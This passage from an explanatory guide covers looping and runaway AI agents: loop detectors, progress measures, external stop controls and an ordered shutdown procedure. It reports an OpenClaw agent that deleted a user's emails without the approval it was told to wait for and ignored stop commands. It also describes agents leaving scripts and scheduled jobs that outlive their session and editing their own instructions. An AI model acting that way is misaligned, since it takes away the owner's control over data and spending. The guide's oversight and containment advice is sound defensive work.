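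| Model | Runs with a loop, before and after | Steps per task, before and after | Tasks solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% and 6.1% | 15.0 and 4.7 | 25.1% and 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% and 12.3% | 15.3 and 8.2 | 45.1% and 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% and 12.9% | 13.5 and 8.8 | 37.7% and 44.8% |

The smallest model improved partly because it gave up or finished sooner. At points where it had previously looped, it submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time after training, compared with 3.6% before. Stopping sooner seems to have had little effect on how many tasks it solved. On the 164 tasks that the trained model answered within four steps on average, both versions solved 30.1%, but the untrained version took 13.0 steps and the trained version took 2.7.

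The method worked less well in unfamiliar settings. In simulated science experiments, a version trained on a wider mix of tasks still looped in 83.5% of runs, down from 96.5%. Its success rate fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

Most owners cannot retrain a model, so they have to respond to loops while the agent runs. The researchers tried several responses with the untrained Qwen3-8B. The last column shows the tokens per task divided by the share of tasks solved.

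| Response to a loop | Tasks solved | Tokens per task | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23,900 | 95,000 |
| Refuse the call and return the earlier result | 25.3% | 24,900 | 98,000 |
| Remind the model that it is stuck | 23.7% | 23,200 | 98,000 |
| Have the model criticise its own work | 24.3% | 24,100 | 99,000 |
| End the run | 21.7% | 21,600 | 100,000 |
| Train the model beforehand | 25.9% | 12,700 | 49,000 |

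None of the responses during the run lowered the cost of a solved task. When the program refused repeated calls, the agent kept proposing them in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as before. The owner would have paid for the text of every refused call. Ending the run used the fewest tokens of the four responses but also ended some runs that would have recovered. Each response was tested once on 300 tasks, so differences of two or three percentage points may be due to chance.

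Ending the run early also saved little because every run stopped after 30 rounds anyway. An agent without a cap could loop for days, so stopping it would save far more. A loop detector is therefore most useful where other limits are loose or missing.

### False alarms and missed loops

An agent waiting for a software build makes the same call and gets the same result, "still running", until the build finishes. If it checks every ten minutes and the loop detector allows three identical results, the fourth triggers an alarm half an hour after the first check. An hour-long build would trigger the alarm every time. The simplest remedy is to exempt status checks from the detector and give them their own deadline and maximum number of checks.

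The detector can also miss a loop when the results differ only in a trivial detail, such as the current time printed by a command. It would have missed Ash's monitoring task, in which each check wrote a timestamp into the file being checked. The program can remove times, process numbers and similar details before comparing results, but somebody has to know which details do not matter for each tool.

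Loops are even harder to detect in a conversation between agents, because a model rarely phrases a message the same way twice. Two agents can thank each other for hours without an exact repeat. Looser matching would catch some of these exchanges but would also raise many false alarms. In the uncompacted runs that Chen and colleagues examined, about three quarters of tasks contained near-duplicates, such as the same tool called with slightly different arguments. These calls were more common in tasks that the agent solved, which suggests they were often a normal part of searching.

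Research on multi-agent systems has found similar problems. MAST, a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025), divides these systems' failures into 14 kinds, grouped under faults in system design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of results. Repeated steps are the most common kind, at 15.7% of recorded failures, and failing to notice that the task is finished accounts for another 12.4%. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, report these figures as results from their own test runs. But the list includes ignoring another agent's input, which makes little sense for the single agents they tested, so the percentages probably come from the original multi-agent data.

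The taxonomy counts failures even in runs that succeed. Jha and colleagues applied it to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash, repeated steps appeared in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Suppose that 75 of 100 runs would succeed if left alone. A rule that stopped every run that contained a repeated step would stop about 53 of those 75 runs and 15 of the other 25, so nearly four fifths of the runs it stopped would have succeeded.

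*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent may need to read the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering. It suggests that Gemini-3-Flash sometimes failed because it did not repeat its checks enough. The other paper, which shares some authors with the first, describes most repeated tool calls as failed commands that the agent ran again without correcting them, and reports no productive reanalysis of old data. An agent may well retry a faulty command, eventually fix it and complete the task, and both descriptions would then be true of the same run.

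These results are also compatible with the finding that loops are associated with failure. The taxonomy's "repeated step" is a broad category, whereas the simple detector flags a repeated call only when the result is identical. Repeating a call may be useful if it returns something new, but usually is not if the result is the same, unless the agent is waiting.

### Comparing detectors and measuring progress

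Detectors differ in what they count, how much repetition they allow and what they do about it.

| Detector | Rule | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLoop | Same call and same result as at any earlier step | One repeat | Labels the step for training |
| OpenHands, an open-source coding agent | Same action and same result in a row | Four times | Flags the agent as stuck |
| OpenClaw's stalled-session check | No recent reply, tool call or change of status | A period of inactivity | Flags the session |
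| Claude Code's /goal command | Turns without any tool use | Several turns | Ends the loop |
| The fault-finding agent built by Jha and colleagues | Same component examined again | Five examinations | Refuses to examine it again |

OpenClaw's stalled-session check detects only silence. The /goal rule catches an agent that only talks, and the OpenHands rule catches one that keeps repeating the same actions. Counting only consecutive repeats would miss an agent that alternates between two calls, so comparing each step with the whole run is safer. Google's Gemini CLI and OpenClaw also have detectors for repeated tool calls. Their settings can change between versions, so the owner should check that the detector is switched on, whether it compares results or only calls, and whether it stops the agent or only logs a warning. The owner can test all of this without using tokens by running the scripted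 stand-in for a model from the test plan.

A rule that detects repetition cannot show whether the work is advancing, so the owner also needs a measure of progress specific to the task. Some measures are easy to inflate. An agent can create a new file every turn without getting closer to its goal, so a file count is useful only if it is limited to files the owner asked for. The number of tests passed is harder to inflate, provided the agent cannot edit the tests.

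The program should compare each result with the best one so far. Suppose that the number of failing tests after each round is

12, 9, 9, 7, 8, 7, 7, 7

The lowest number, 7, first appears in the fourth round, and the next four rounds do not improve on it. A rule that allows three rounds without a new lowest number would pause the agent after the eighth round. If the rule instead compared each round only with the previous one, the sixth round would count as progress because the number fell from 8 to 7, and an agent that kept breaking and repairing the same test would never be paused.

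Research tasks have no tests, so the owner might count new facts or sources instead. Judging whether a fact is really new usually means paying for another model. The count can also rise indefinitely, because a poisoned source like the one in Forcepoint's demonstration always leads to another new topic. The owner therefore also needs a fixed limit on the total number of searches.

For conversations, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, suggest a way round the problem of changing wording. They studied debates in which several models discuss a question over several rounds. Their warning system tracks the agents' answers rather than the text of their messages: whether the agents disagree, how often they change their answers, whether they switch back and forth, and how confident they say they are. They trained it on 304 debates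 to predict trouble in the next round, and they report that, before the final answer, it caught nearly all the problems it was designed to predict, though its usefulness also depends on a low rate of false alarms.

In the same study, 91.2% of 500 debates that reached the correct answer contained at least one communication error, so an alarm triggered by any error would have interrupted almost all of them. Some errors were more closely linked to failure. Agents stuck to a wrong interpretation of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

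An open-ended chat such as the relay between Ash and Flux has no answers to track. The owner can give the program something to track by requiring each agent to end its message with a short line in a fixed format, stating, for example, the proposal it currently supports and the points still open. If those lines stay the same for three rounds, the program can close the conversation, even if the rest of the text keeps changing.

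Since every detector makes mistakes, the program should start with responses that the owner can easily undo. When it detects a repeated call, it might first log the call, then pause the run and message the owner. It needs to end the run only if nobody answers within a set time or the run reaches a fixed limit. A false alarm then delays the work but leaves it intact.

### How many companies have loop breakers

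Between 27 August and 5 September 2026, the technology consultancy Cognizant (2026) surveyed 250 senior managers in the United States, Britain and India who were responsible for technology spending at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Of these companies, 97% had had an agent session exceed its expected cost or activity, and 36% said that such a session had materially affected their budget or operations. The least common safeguard in the survey was "loop and retry breakers", which stop an agent that is repeating itself and which 32% of the companies had. Fewer than half (46%) had defined, for most of their workflows, when a person should step in.

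Cognizant has a commercial interest in these figures, because the article advertises its product for making AI costs predictable. The definition is also loose, because it covers any session that cost more than expected, including one that did useful work and stopped by itself, which would not be a runaway.

The 97% also says little about how often sessions go wrong, since one bad session is enough to count a company. If each session independently exceeds expectations with probability p, a company that runs n sessions has at least one bad session with probability

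1 − (1 − p)^n

With 1,000 sessions, this reaches 97% when p is only 0.35%, about one session in 285. Large companies may run many more than 1,000 sessions. The 32% is more useful to someone deciding what to install, although it also relies on managers' reports about their own systems.

### A stop control outside the conversation

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X in February 2026 how she lost control of an OpenClaw agent. She had asked it to go through her inbox, suggest what to delete or archive, and wait for her approval. The agent had handled a small test inbox without trouble. Her real inbox was much larger, and by her account the agent's context filled up, compaction dropped the instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails. She told it to stop from her phone, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer hosting it to stop it there.

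Her explanation is a user's diagnosis after the event, but it fits the controlled test described earlier, in which an agent deleted emails without approval only after compaction. It does not explain why the typed commands failed. OpenClaw handles one run at a time in each session, so a message may have to wait for the run it is meant to stop. If the message does reach the model, it is a small part of a long context, and the model may misread it or prioritise the original task.

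Some agent programs recognise a special stop command and act on it before it reaches the model. This is better than an ordinary message, but it only works if the program is responsive and the owner types the command exactly. A reliable stop control does not depend on the model reading anything. The owner can stop the container from its host machine, revoke the agent's key at the model provider, or withdraw its mailbox access at the email provider. If the agent is deleting emails, withdrawing mailbox access is the surest option because it also stops any script the agent has already started.

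An owner who is often away from the machine should be able to do at least one of these things from a phone. The agent must not be able to undo it, so the control should belong to an account that the agent cannot use. The owner should also test the control at an awkward moment, such as while the agent is running a long command.

The same principle applies to loop control during normal operation. Sebin and colleagues recommend putting stopping conditions and loop detection in software outside the model. Jha and colleagues provide some evidence for this. In their fault-finding agent, ordinary software decides what the model examines next and when the investigation ends. It limits each component to five examinations and records a component as undecided if the model keeps changing its verdict. With GPT-5.1, this agent identified 88.6% of the true causes in at least two of three runs. When the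 researchers gave the model the same procedure as written instructions and let it manage the investigation itself, the figure was 2.9%. The software did much more than prevent loops, so the limits explain only part of the difference. But the result is a strong reason not to rely on a model to follow a complicated stopping procedure by itself.

### Shutting down a runaway

If the owner does the steps in the wrong order, an agent can restart, refill a disk or lose evidence.

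| Step | What to do | How to tell that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the runaway | Find out what started each of the last few turns | No person is prompting the agent |
| 2. Block new work and spending | Disconnect message channels, revoke the model key, turn off automatic top-ups | The provider rejects new calls |
| 3. Stop timers and scheduled jobs | Disable heartbeats, the agent's own jobs, and jobs in the operating system | No job is due to run |
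| 4. End all processes | Stop the whole container, service or user account | The list of the agent's processes is empty |
| 5. Free disk space | Save the evidence, then delete caches and oversized logs | Free space rises and stays up |
| 6. Restore memory | Compare memory files with a backup | The files open and contain what they should |
| 7. Check for leftovers | Look for new files, keys, rules and messages | The owner can explain every change |
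| 8. Reconcile the bill | Compare the provider's records with the agent's | Usage stops at the time of the shutdown |

This order suits an agent that is wasting resources. If the agent is deleting data, sending messages or making purchases, the owner should immediately withdraw its access and end its processes, then investigate.

**Confirming the runaway.** Flux's owner shut it down because of a loop that people were keeping going. The log should show whether a person, another agent, a heartbeat or a scheduled job started each turn. If it doesn't, an owner can mute the channel for a minute and see whether the agent continues. This check should be short, because a fast agent with a long context can cost several dollars a minute.

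**Blocking work and spending.** Revoking the key stops every program that uses it from calling the model, including scripts that call the model on their own. This is another reason to give each agent its own key. The agent's program may respond by retrying and logging each failure, so the owner should take the next steps immediately. Commands already running do not need the model and will continue.

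**Stopping timers.** The owner should disable OpenClaw's heartbeats as described earlier. An agent with shell access may also have created jobs in the operating system's scheduler, and the agent program does not list these. Many agent programs run as a service that the operating system restarts within seconds if the program crashes or is killed, so the owner has to stop them through the service manager. Saving a copy of the job list before disabling anything will help to explain what happened.

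**Ending background scripts.** When an agent's shell starts a script in the background, the script runs as a separate process with its own process number. If the agent then stops, the operating system assigns the script to a new parent process and lets it keep running. Ash's two monitoring scripts would have survived in this way, and a search for the agent's child processes would no longer have found them.

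The owner should therefore list the processes before stopping anything, then stop the whole group instead of a single process. On Linux, stopping the agent's container or service normally ends the scripts too, because they stay in its control group after their parent process ends. On a machine without control groups, the owner can run the agent under its own user account and end every process under that account. Restarting the computer also ends the scripts, but any job set to run at start-up will run again.

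If the owner wants to study what the agent was doing, freezing its processes before shutting them down preserves their working memory. Frozen processes still occupy that memory, and outside services may close their connections, so freezing is a short-term measure.

**Freeing disk space.** The owner should delete files only after the processes have ended, because a deleted file still takes up space while a process has it open, and a running agent would refill the disk. The owner should first copy the logs to another machine, especially the entries from when the fault began. If the disk is full, deleting the reserve file described earlier frees enough room to work. Caches and temporary files are the safest to delete next. Memory files and databases should stay until the owner has checked them.

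**Restoring memory.** A full disk may have left some files empty or cut off partway through. The owner should set each damaged file aside and restore the last good version from before the fault began. The owner also has to read everything the agent added during the runaway, because an intact note such as "always answer Flux" or "keep checking this folder" will restart the loop as soon as the agent reads it.

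**Checking for leftovers.** The agent may have left behind access keys, installed skills, changes to its own instructions, mailbox forwarding rules or a task running on another machine. Another agent may also still be replying to a request it made. The owner can find most local changes by comparing the current files with a backup, but has to check the agent's record of actions and its accounts at outside services for the rest.

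The restart should be gradual. The agent can first run with its message channels disconnected and a low spending limit, long enough to include at least one heartbeat. The operator should also read the list of scheduled jobs, because a weekly job might not run again for seven days.

**Reconciling the bill.** The provider's usage page shows what each key or project spent, usually by the day or hour. The owner should compare these figures with the agent's own count, which may be too low for the reasons given earlier. Charges can take a while to appear, so the comparison is worth repeating the next day. Any usage dated after the shutdown means something is still running, probably with a second key or on another machine. In that case, the owner has to go back to the second step.
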